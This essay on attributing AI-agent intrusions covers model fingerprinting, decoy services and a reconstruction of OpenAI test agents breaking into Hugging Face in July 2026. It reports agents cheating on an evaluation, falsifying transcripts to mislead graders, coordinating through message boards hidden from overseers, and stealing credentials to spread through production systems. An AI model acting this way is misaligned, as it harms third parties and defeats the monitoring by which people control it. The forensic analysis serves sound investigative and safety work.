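The new result concerns a finite list of probabilistic models. Cebrian and colleagues construct two models that can each write a string of x's of any length, but with different probabilities. Their formulas imply that model 1 writes an odd-length string half the time and model 2 five-sixths of the time. If an adversary presents the strings from shortest to longest, the sequence is the same for both models, so the observer can never be sure which one is the source.

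The proof relies on the adversary controlling the order of the strings. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that if the strings arrived as often as the model really produced them, their frequencies could reveal the source over time. Few strings would be needed in their example. Twenty from model 1 would typically include ten of odd length, and such a sample is about 357 times as probable under model 1 as under model 2. Real attackers control some of what investigators see, since they can delete logs and hide files. But an attacker who lets a model choose its own commands does not usually rearrange them to hide how often the model uses each one.

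The theorem therefore doesn't rule out identifying the model behind a real intrusion. It also doesn't describe the tenant's problem very well. Models 1 and 2 differ in how often they produce each string, so a fair sample separates them. Identical copies produce each string equally often, so they are indistinguishable even without an adversary.

Cebrian and colleagues also estimate how many models an investigator might have to consider. Their data covered 359 language models and 112 datasets as of January 2025. Fine-tuning each open model on any one of the datasets would give more than 30,000 possible models, and that number would double about every six months. Many of these models may not exist. The hospital's investigators would have a much shorter list if the host state told them which models the tenant had installed.

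The computation is also manageable for a single case. Cebrian and colleagues optimistically estimate that the Frontier supercomputer could check a 100,000-token text against every known model in 1.3 seconds, if investigators had all the weights. Checking everything that Americans generate with AI in a year would take about 200 years, but investigators don't need to do that to study an intrusion.

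### What can still differ between identical copies

Copies with the same weights often run under different conditions, which can affect their output in measurable ways. Some of these conditions point to a run and others to a machine or an operator:

| What differs | What it marks | How easily it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | The operator, or a single run if each has its own instructions | Within seconds, by editing some text |
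| Memory and context | The run | At every step, and another run can copy them |
| Scaffold | The operator's choice of software, which many others may share | By installing another program or changing its defaults |
| Sampling settings | The operator | With any request |
| Numerical precision | The installation on a machine | By loading a version of the weights with different rounding |
| Hardware | The type of machine | By moving the copy to another server |
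| Serving software and load | The machine at a particular time | The software with an update, the load from moment to moment |

Richardeau and colleagues measured several of these effects by running 25 open-weight models in 237 configurations, varying the system prompt, the numerical precision and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. FLIPS identified the right configuration 77 percent of the time with 32 sequences, while LLMmap, retrained for the task, did so at most 33 percent of the time. They call each configuration an "instance", so two runs in the same configuration would count as one instance, and FLIPS could not tell them apart.

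FLIPS recognised some system prompts much more easily than others. It correctly identified configurations with a prompt known to make models more harmful 86 percent of the time, but those with a conservative or liberal persona prompt only 57 and 55 percent of the time. If the tenant's attackers had special instructions, a test like this might help find copies that still had them. It would not separate forty runs that all had the same instructions, and deleting the prompt after the attack would remove the evidence.

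Temperature also affects accuracy. FLIPS recognised 98 percent of configurations at a temperature of 0.4 but only 72 percent at 1.0, because more randomness obscures the patterns in a model's output. An operator can change the temperature with each request, so a match today is fairly weak evidence about a run last month.

Memory is the most specific difference between two runs, but fingerprinting methods do not measure it directly. To test how a particular history would have affected a copy's answers, investigators must give the copy that history, which means they must already have the record they were looking for.

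The scaffold can affect behaviour so strongly that it obscures which model is running. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) let 14 models browse websites and recorded their clicks, scrolling and timing. Within one scaffold, a classifier trained on these recordings identified the most recognisable model with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines missed and mistaken identifications in one figure). When the classifier was trained on one scaffold and tested on another, its performance fell almost to chance. Training on both raised the average score to between 0.74 and 0.81. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) similarly warns that a fingerprint taken from a model in direct conversation may not carry over to a coding agent.

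Numerical precision is a borderline case. Operators often round a model's weights to 8 or 4 bits each to save memory, so the copies are no longer strictly identical. Coarser rounding is easier to detect. At a temperature of 1.0 and with no system prompt, FLIPS recognised 87 percent of the 4-bit versions and 61 percent of the 8-bit ones. Gao and colleagues' test had much less power to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

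Hardware affects the output because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps matters. If we round to three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. Different processors and serving programs add numbers in different orders. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

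In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) used such differences to identify the type of graphics processor (GPU) a model was running on. They were right between 83.9 and 100 percent of the time, but in a white-box setting, where the investigator has access to the model itself. An intrusion victim has much less information.

Some of the variation also comes from a server's other work. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which examined three Nvidia processors and Huawei's Ascend 910, explains that a single GPU can give varying results because it processes prompts in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the calculations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that results also varied with the type and number of GPUs, and that calculating with 32-bit numbers largely removed the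 variation. The same server might therefore answer the same prompt differently a minute later, so the variation is a poor way to identify an individual machine.

Even a perfect reading of the hardware would reveal only the type of machine. Suppose the tenant's 1,200 runs were spread evenly over twelve servers, six with one type of GPU and six with another. Knowing which type the attacker used would halve the number of candidate runs. That provides one of the 10.2 bits investigators need to identify a run, and it wouldn't help if all the servers had the same type of GPU.

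### Why an intrusion is a poor place to take a fingerprint

Most of the figures above come from tests in which researchers chose the tasks, recorded complete responses and repeated them as often as they liked. The hospital has commands, network traffic and some files, with little free text apart from the ransom note. The run that attacked it may no longer exist. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, call this position "blind and passive", because the defender sees only the effects of the agent's actions and can't question the model.

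Some newer methods use actions instead of text, but they don't solve this problem. *AgentTrace* (2026) infers the model from an agent's tool calls and the errors they cause. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a two-sample test to an agent's choice of tools. Both require the investigator to design the agent's tasks, and AgentTrace also needs a list of candidate models. They would work better for inspecting the tenant's copies than for examining the hospital's logs.

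Commands alone give some evidence of which model issued them. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues describe an earlier system, Trace, that identified the correct model family in 98 percent of sessions from the shell commands an agent ran on a decoy server. But there were only seven candidate models, one from each family, and all of them attacked in the same scenario. Identifying the model family in a real intrusion would probably be much harder, since the attacker's model, task and scaffold may all be unfamiliar.

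To get better evidence, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues built decoy services that require an attacker to write text. One offers the passwords and keys for a set of electrical substations, but releases them only after the visitor names the model it runs on and writes a log entry, a risk assessment and a plan for undoing the change. The agent supplies the text to get the passwords, so the defender doesn't have to trick it with hidden instructions.

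Researchers tested 15 models in several scaffolds. Writing style alone identified the model in 45 percent of runs on one decoy and 54 percent on another. Accuracy rose to 90 to 92 percent when they used the name the agent gave if it looked valid, and style otherwise. Most of that accuracy therefore came from agents giving their names. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the agents did so in 92 percent of runs, and the combined method's accuracy dropped to 8 percent. Style alone was still 77 percent accurate in this test, but the classifier already had examples of every model, scaffold and task involved, which real investigators may lack.

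Scaffolds are easier to identify because many of their behaviours are fixed in code. Another decoy exposes three credentials in different formats, and certain scaffolds mask some of them before the model can read them. The decoy also leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds to see when the scaffold times out, and records whether the agent sends its requests together or one after another. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues used this behaviour to identify the right scaffold out of four in 92 percent of runs.

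The hospital would have needed to install such decoys before the attack. Even then, runs with the same weights, scaffold and instructions would have written their log entries in the same style and given up on the slow request after the same time. As in the South Korean breaches, the attacker's own files can reveal far more. In one campaign that Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues cite, the attacker accidentally left session logs and configuration files exposed, which let the security company Palo Alto Networks identify both the model, from DeepSeek, and the scaffold, Hermes Agent, without a fingerprint.

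## Finding the operator: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The attackers' own files also helped to identify who was behind the best-documented intrusion by AI agents. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. For a week afterwards, Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but did not know who was responsible, while OpenAI had the agents' logs but had not noticed that they had attacked another company.

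### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole operation to "an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder entered through the service that processes datasets, collected credentials, and spread through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. It worked from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and sent its instructions through public services. Its scaffold looked like one built for security research. Hugging Face did not know which model was involved, but thought it could be either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any.

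A criminal group, a foreign intelligence service or a company running a test could have left these traces. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and suggests this would have caused an international crisis. Nothing Hugging Face had published by 16 July ruled out a Chinese company as the source.

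Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction on 27 July, covering about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. It groups them into about 6,280 clusters. A cluster here means a group of actions, fewer than three on average, and not a set of intrusions by one actor. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals, which range from 1,130 on 13 July to 7,677 on 11 July, when the agents first got into Hugging Face.

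The agents had not yet reached Hugging Face on 9 July, but the company could count 3,779 actions for that date because it had obtained some of the attacker's own logs. The agents had taken over an outside service for testing code and launched the attack from it, and Hugging Face retrieved the logs from that service while fighting off the intrusion. It then matched the commands in them with its own records. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked requests to help analyse the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

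Fortune (2026) reported that most of the agent's actions failed and that it made every destructive request to Hugging Face's cloud systems as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. The dry runs are some evidence against extortion or sabotage, but not against espionage, since a spy would also avoid breaking things.

The choice of target was a better clue to the operator. The only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of how well AI agents find and exploit software flaws. An agent that steals the solutions to a test is probably taking it, so the operator was probably someone evaluating a model. Hugging Face inferred that the agent was trying to cheat, but it published this only after OpenAI had come forward, and OpenAI contributed to the reconstruction, so it is unclear how much Hugging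 Face would have worked out alone. The inference was also slightly wrong, since Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them.

Hugging Face's record did not show how many agents there were. The company's summary of 27 July still refers to "the agent" and calls the launchpad the base for the entire campaign. If many runs send their commands through one machine, they may look to the victim like a single busy intruder.

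Another outside view came from HiddenLayer, a security company that found two public repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen files. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes 510 files from less than nine hours of the attack, which contained a lot of duplicated work. The attacker had built one login procedure at least three times and had guessed file names that a directory listing would have shown. HiddenLayer thought several instances might have been working in parallel, but a single agent with a short memory, or one whose sandbox kept resetting, could have left the same evidence.

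The tools were also unreliable evidence of who had built them. On the same day, the attacker produced sound encryption and a crude eight-line program for stealing credentials. HiddenLayer acknowledged that its analysis of the files could not independently prove their origin.

### How the two investigations met

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

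At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity involving Artifactory, the internal service that supplied software packages to the agents under test. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation but saw no connection with Hugging Face. The Hugging Face intrusion had ended on 13 July, and the agents were now attacking OpenAI's own systems. This alert would not have occurred if the evaluations had stopped when the intrusion ended. Some of the agents ran on a third model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, and they had found keys that earlier agents left behind.

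The investigators then made the link in four steps:

1. They found that an earlier ExploitGym run had used a file on an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to a single account there, which the agents had used to store tools and stolen data.
2. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them.
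3. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion.
4. Hugging Face also reported that the Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in its investigation.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk by OpenAI staff, identifies the reply about the credentials as the moment OpenAI realised what had happened. How much that reply proved depends on why Hugging Face had replaced the credentials, because by 16 July it had begun replacing credentials widely as a precaution. If it had replaced a fifth of them at random and OpenAI had sent a list of twelve, about two would have matched by chance. OpenAI does not give the length of its list, but it reports that Hugging Face had detected the theft of the two that matched, which makes coincidence much less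 likely. Even so, OpenAI's report concludes from the credentials only that the two companies were possibly investigating the same incident.

The hostname was probably better evidence, because few outsiders would have had a reason to use the name of an internal OpenAI server. The Organization 1 account was weaker evidence on its own, because it belonged to an unrelated user whose credentials had leaked onto the internet, and other attackers could have used it. But two separate groups of attackers are unlikely to have used the same leaked account, stolen the same credentials and left traces of the same server within a few days.

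Hugging Face may therefore have had a clue to OpenAI's identity before OpenAI called. OpenAI's report does not state when Hugging Face found the hostname or whether an outsider could have recognised it as OpenAI's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 22 July that Hugging Face had learned only that week that OpenAI was responsible.

All this evidence led to OpenAI's test environment but did not identify a model. OpenAI could then look up the models because it had set up the evaluations. Neither company mentions using a model fingerprint in its initial statement, in Hugging Face's summary of its reconstruction or in OpenAI's technical report.

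A fingerprint would probably not have helped Hugging Face. Most of the attack came from an internal research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used, so outsiders had no sample of its output for comparison. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercially available, but OpenAI was testing it without the usual safeguards and system prompts. OpenAI later found that its production scaffold and system prompt could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. An investigator who tested whether the commercial version would attack infrastructure might therefore have wrongly ruled out GPT-5.6 Sol.

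### Did the FBI tell OpenAI?

In some retellings, the FBI called OpenAI on 18 or 19 July to tell it about the attack. The claim seems to have developed from Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (25 July 2026), which mentions no such call. According to one of its sources, Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI alerted Hugging Face. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation, and the bureau declined to comment.

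Later summaries made the order of events sound more like cause and effect. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported only the order, in which OpenAI noticed the attack after someone had notified the FBI. But Paganini's *Reuters* (2026), a post about the Reuters story, said OpenAI discovered the breach "only after FBI involvement", which a reader could easily take to mean that the FBI had told OpenAI.

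OpenAI says its own monitoring alert prompted its investigation, and its technical report doesn't mention the FBI. Reuters could not establish what led OpenAI's staff to search their logs that weekend, so a call from the FBI remains possible, but no good evidence supports the claim.

The accounts also differ about when the two companies first spoke. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and three other people told Reuters it was on or around 20 July, three days after the customer inquiry that OpenAI describes. The four may not have known about the inquiry, or may have counted only the conversation about OpenAI's agents. Willison lists the inquiry under 16 July.

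What OpenAI had discovered without help matters more. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and then wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The later technical report shows that this was only partly true. OpenAI's staff had detected a different attack, on OpenAI's own systems, and needed information from Hugging Face to connect the two. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

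### From one agent framework to hundreds of agents

The public description of the attacker changed several times in under six weeks. On 16 July, Hugging Face described an autonomous agent framework running on an unknown model. On 21 July, OpenAI attributed the attack to "a combination of OpenAI models", namely GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. A week later, OpenAI said the pre-release model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. On 26 August, Wijk and colleagues described about 700 agents running on the two models.

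These descriptions are compatible because Hugging Face was describing the scaffold, OpenAI the weights, and Wijk and colleagues the runs. Some news reports confused these levels. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* described the two models as "two autonomous OpenAI agents", while Reuters wrote of one agent powered by both. A government that relied on either report would have looked for one or two culprits among hundreds.

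Each fact could come only from someone with the right records, and most of those records belonged to OpenAI:

| Fact | Who had the evidence | When they could have known | When it became public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI agent system had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July |
| OpenAI was the operator | OpenAI; perhaps Hugging Face, through the hostname | OpenAI from 11 July, Hugging Face by 20 July | 21 July |
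| The agents ran on two models | OpenAI | 11 to 13 July | 21 July |
| Agents in OpenAI's tests were leaving one another messages | OpenAI | Late May | Partly on 25 July, in detail on 5 August |
| About 700 agents took part | OpenAI | Mid-July | 26 August |

OpenAI often had the evidence well before it understood it. An internal team saw agents using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June, after another alert, responders linked suspicious network traffic to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages. It estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

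OpenAI first described the message board publicly at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Fortune (2026) reported from the talk that agents had been working together for months before the attack. This made it much harder to describe the culprit as one agent that had escaped from a test.

An operator's records can also help separate attacks that a victim would naturally group together. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to create repositories and run programs on Hugging Face. OpenAI says this was part of unrelated research and that it has no evidence of a connection with the July intrusion. The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) reported in September that independent investigators had attributed earlier probing, through two compromised user accounts, to OpenAI's agents. An analyst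 at Hugging Face could reasonably assign all this activity to one actor because the operator and target were the same. The analyst would need OpenAI's logs to find out whether the same runs were involved, or whether later runs used what earlier ones had learned.

### Without a willing operator

OpenAI disclosed its role the day after it discovered the link, but it was slower in another case. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents that spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant programming wiki, to share ways of cheating on OpenAI's tests. Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by these agents.

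The researchers had to identify the operator from outside. About half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, which is weak evidence. The researchers also found that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors linked to known OpenAI addresses looked at the site. They concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably seen the pages and shut the agents down. The sudden stop is better evidence because an unconnected visitor could not have caused it, though the timing could still have been a coincidence. OpenAI confirmed its role only after Reuters published the story, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

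Even in the Hugging Face case, Nolan reports, OpenAI set the terms of the outside review, which covered roughly the week of the breach and gave the investigators only a few days in its offices. Wijk and colleagues could describe the terms of their work, but OpenAI had the right to remove other non-public information from their report. They state that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions.

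The investigators in the hospital case would have no operator like OpenAI to approach. They could still study the hospital's logs, any logs they recovered from hacked machines elsewhere, and whatever the attacker had stored in public. Hugging Face reconstructed much of its intrusion from such material. But the steps that connected the intrusion to OpenAI, and later to its models and runs, would be much harder:

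- Noticing the attack from the other side. OpenAI's alert came from its own monitoring tool. A tenant might have similar tools, but it would have no obligation to share an alert, and the runs responsible might be able to delete it.
- Finding the attacker's storage account. Hugging Face had found the account at Organization 1, but its registered owner was a stranger with leaked credentials. Asking the platform for the owner's name would have led to another victim.
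- Comparing stolen credentials. The hospital would know which passwords had been stolen, but would need someone to search the tenant's files for them. A match would also not prove who stole them. The repositories that HiddenLayer found were public and contained working credentials, so anyone watching could have copied them.
- Recognising a server. OpenAI could confirm that the hostname was its own. If a tenant rented its machines, perhaps only the hosting company could connect a name or address with it.
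- Identifying the models. OpenAI looked up which models it had been testing. For a tenant, the host state would have to supply a list or let investigators examine the copies.
- Counting the agents. This took OpenAI's transcripts. The hospital's own logs might suggest one agent or hundreds.

The host state could take over some of this work if it had the legal power to search the tenant's servers and demand records from hosting companies. It would have to act quickly, because little data may remain after a run ends, and runs that are still active could delete the rest. OpenAI made the link about a day after the alert, but it controlled its own logs and test systems and had help from a victim that had already investigated.

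## Working out which run did what from the operator's records

OpenAI admitted that it had operated the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but its admission did not establish which runs had done what. The fullest attempt to find out is an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Because most of the suspected runs shared the same weights, the investigators relied on records of what each run had written and read.

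### Matching messages to runs

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the agents' message board with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split up to fit the board. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. OpenAI also provided about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one run and including the model's full reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long.

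To find out which run had written a message, the investigators searched the transcripts for the tool call (the command through which an agent acts) that had posted it. Each transcript covers one run, so a match identifies the author. To find the message's readers, they looked for runs that had retrieved it and then acted on it.

Tracing which run read what matters because copies with the same weights often have the same ideas. On 9 July, one agent set up a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent set one up too. The second agent had reasoned its way to the idea because the board was overcrowded, and Wijk and colleagues believe it was a separate invention, although it could easily pass for imitation. A later agent looked inside an existing mailbox and then made its own on the same pattern, which is much better evidence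 that one run influenced another.

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected for their first two visits by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they sampled 100 messages from the board, 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and they could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI later traced three more. It then ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location, and found 1,196. Searching for known steps of the attack had missed most of the activity. It had also led the investigators to mistake "PHASEONE", which was part of an agent's name, for a stage of a joint project.

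They repeated the test with the larger set on 100 randomly chosen messages and found the exact tool call behind 93. For six others they could identify the agent but not the action, and for one they found neither. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95 percent of the board's messages, and that the transcripts captured slightly more than 90 percent of the activity on the board.

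The sample alone doesn't quite support the first estimate. If the true failure rate were 5 percent, a sample of 100 would contain at most one failure about 4 percent of the time. The test also covered only messages on the main board. Agents communicated in other places, including Hugging Face datasets, though the investigators think little of the traffic went through those places. Both the test and the second search would have missed a run that attacked Hugging Face without using the main board, although the first search might have caught it.

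### Counting the participants

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of runs. About 1,200 used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran OpenAI's internal research prototype, and 5 percent ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Runs of both models attacked Hugging Face directly. OpenAI reports that one GPT-5.6 Sol run used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. Another repeated an exploit and ran code on a production server, and two more read rows from protected datasets.

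The figure of 700 depends on what counts as taking part. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classifier read the transcripts and flag runs that attacked Hugging Face or did work clearly meant to help the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials. Counting only the runs that sent commands to Hugging Face's servers would probably give a lower figure.

Of the 533 runs that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in, some perhaps only briefly. About 50 stayed out. At least one agent recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided to avoid them. A host state that wanted to spare the runs that stayed out would need a very accurate classifier. A classifier that misjudged 5 percent of each group would wrongly accuse only two or three runs that had stayed out, but it would clear about 24 participants. Nearly a third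 of the runs it cleared would be participants.

Most runs do not seem to have joined because another agent told them to. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven hoped to learn about the program that would score their test, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

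### Names, successors and impostors

The agents chose their own names, often based on their task number. The one that started the main board on the evening of 8 July called itself PHASEONE10841. Three agents that probably shared another task called themselves 23619B, 23619E and 23619F. Once the investigators had nearly all the transcripts, they found that each name usually referred to the same run throughout, though agents sometimes misidentified one another.

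About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the board, a new run arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. It chose a similar but distinct name so that others could tell the two apart. OpenAI redacted the end of that name, and Wijk and colleagues write it as PHASEONE[big]. PHASEONE10841 posted a compressed file of its findings for PHASEONE[big], which then skipped inspecting some source code because PHASEONE10841 had already done so. PHASEONE[big] now knew the results of work it had not done, so its knowledge did not prove that it had taken part. PHASEONE10841 kept running and later tested a technique that had grown out of PHASEONE[big]'s projects.

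PHASEONE[big] sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from close to 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent by 11 July. Of 30 randomly chosen runs, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big] through one or more other agents. Most of that work concerned ways to cheat on the test, and PHASEONE[big] was not one of the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack. An investigator who looked for the attack's main coordinator by counting assignments could therefore have picked the wrong run.

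AI analysts identified eleven other agents as the most important coordinators of the attack. All eleven suspects had stopped running by early on 12 July, when a large share of the runs ended at the same moment, probably because of an outside process. Other runs were still using access gained in the attack when Hugging Face locked the attackers out the following day.

At about 07:00 UTC on 13 July, one agent admitted on the board that it had confused two names, posted as someone else and triggered an unwanted response. Another agent worried in its reasoning that someone might be doing this on purpose, since anyone could post under any name.

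An agent named CDA23, which was coordinating others that day, then announced that future orders to go ahead would need a digital signature. To sign messages, an agent creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other beside its name. It signs each message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. The check fails if the message has been changed. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and posted 429 signed messages, 90 of them from CDA23.

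Unlike names alone, the signatures show that the same key produced a series of messages, so an agent could not easily have inserted a false order into another's series. Anyone with a copy of the board can check the signatures without seeing OpenAI's transcripts or trusting OpenAI. But no one had verified the first claim to a name, so an impostor could have published a key under that name. The key also isn't tied to a particular run. If a run had passed its private key to a successor along with its notes, both could have signed as the same agent.

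The agents didn't always use the scheme properly. One considered checking a message's signature, but seems to have assumed it was genuine and acted on the message. The scheme also came too late to help with most of the Hugging Face attack. The first public key appeared at 07:33 on 13 July, less than seven hours before the last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction.

### Which run did it?

Many runs can contribute to one intrusion, as the steps that led into Hugging Face's servers show. The table combines the account by Wijk and colleagues with times from OpenAI's report.

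| Time (UTC) | Step | Run that took it | Other runs involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 July, about 08:00 | Considered asking the board for Hugging Face credentials, then did so | PHASEONE10841 | None known |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Found working credentials and posted them | 38148c | MARB051 had probably assigned the search |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Made a Hugging Face server disclose internal data through a malicious dataset | 38148c | None known |
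| 11 July, soon afterwards | Reproduced the exploit and posted its version | CURRENT | 38148c had developed it |
| 11 July, from about 06:00 | Began downloading private data in large numbers | Many runs | MARB051 had raised the alert and set up a place to organise the work |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Ran its own commands on a production server | JAN183411 | An earlier run had shown that this was possible |
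| 11 to 12 July | Spread to other parts of Hugging Face's systems | Many runs | JAN183411 and LILY were assigning work |

Several instances may be responsible even for obtaining the credentials. PHASEONE10841 raised the idea and 38148c found them. Wijk and colleagues think MARB051 had assigned the search, because 38148c noted in its reasoning that it needed to report to MARB, but they had left OpenAI's offices by then and could not confirm it. They also write that 38148c found two working credentials, whereas OpenAI counts 14. The discrepancy does not affect which instance found them, but it shows that two investigations with access to the same operator's records can disagree about a simple fact.

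Run 38148c was clearly responsible for the first disclosure of internal data, but it did not turn the attack into a mass effort alone. Hundreds of other runs joined after CURRENT posted a working reproduction and MARB051 began to organise them. Judging which run did the most damage would require comparing one run's invention with another's decision to publish it, and the transcripts do not show how much weight each deserves.

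The move from reading files to running commands happened in a similar way. According to OpenAI, an agent confirmed that a flaw would let it run a command on the server, but did not run one. Soon afterwards, another agent used the same flaw to run a command. This second agent was apparently JAN183411, which later became one of the main coordinators. Whether the earlier run shares the blame depends on whether confirming the flaw counts as part of the break-in.

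OpenAI also attributes "the principal confirmed Hugging Face compromise chain" to one instance of its internal model. Wijk and colleagues divide the early steps among several runs, and OpenAI's own narrative describes separate agents at work. The single attribution and the divided one could both be right if one run repeated most of the chain after others had completed parts of it. But someone who read only OpenAI's sentence would probably look for just one responsible run.

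A run can also help with one part of an attack and prevent another. One agent considered using a hacked email account to ask a researcher for access to a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. 38148c, the run that had found the stolen credentials, vetoed the idea because it would amount to social engineering (manipulating a person into granting access), and the first agent dropped it.

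The records therefore support accusing a run of a particular act much better than accusing it of carrying out the attack. In the hospital case, the run that locked the patient records might have received a password from one run and the locking program from another. The hospital's government could accuse each run of its own act if it had records like OpenAI's.

### What weakens the records

Most of the transcripts were missing some of the run's activity. The agents' isolated environments sometimes reset, which returned a run to an earlier state and erased its memory of recent events and that part of its transcript, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages were sent during these missing periods. Both came from the same agent, which had noticed messages under its own name that it did not remember sending. A run could therefore sincerely deny something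 it had done. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets removed 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after the agents found the board.

Other transcripts ended too early. In one case, a background script automatically posted a sampled message more than three hours after the last entry in the transcript of the run that had started the script. The investigators think the run was probably still active and its final records were missing. If the run had ended, the script was still acting without it. To attribute an automated action, investigators need the record of which run started the script, and that record may be much older than the action.

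The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues filled the gaps by finding moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a website. They then spaced the actions between each pair of such moments evenly. To test this, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 percent of estimates fell within five minutes of the true time, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without one.

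Errors of a few minutes hardly matter for an overall timeline, but they can reverse the order of two actions by different runs. A run might then appear to have copied an exploit before anyone had posted it, or it might gain a false alibi. One agent seemed to have falsified its records before the board existed. Wijk and colleagues suspect that the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the agent had not falsified anything.

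Three people could not read over a thousand long transcripts in six days, so AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the analysis. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For example, one failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it submitted a change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an AI analyst lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

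This matters even more for a tenant, whose own copies of the model might be the cheapest analysts available for its records. Using an unrelated model would remove one obvious reason for bias, but people would still need to check the important passages themselves, as the investigators tried to do here.

Some entries in the records were also false. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts for cheating, and many looked for ways to mislead it. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, over 7 percent of the total, in which an agent had deliberately falsified the record of a command or its result. The true number is probably higher, since the classifier missed some cases, including one by PHASEONE10841. In their short summary, Wijk and colleagues describe all the cases they saw as easy to notice. These were small tests, and the agents rarely seemed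 interested in deceiving human investigators.

OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts might be true if those logs were separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. But Wijk and colleagues describe specific false results in what they understood to be the real transcripts, so their account is stronger evidence about the records an outside investigator would receive.

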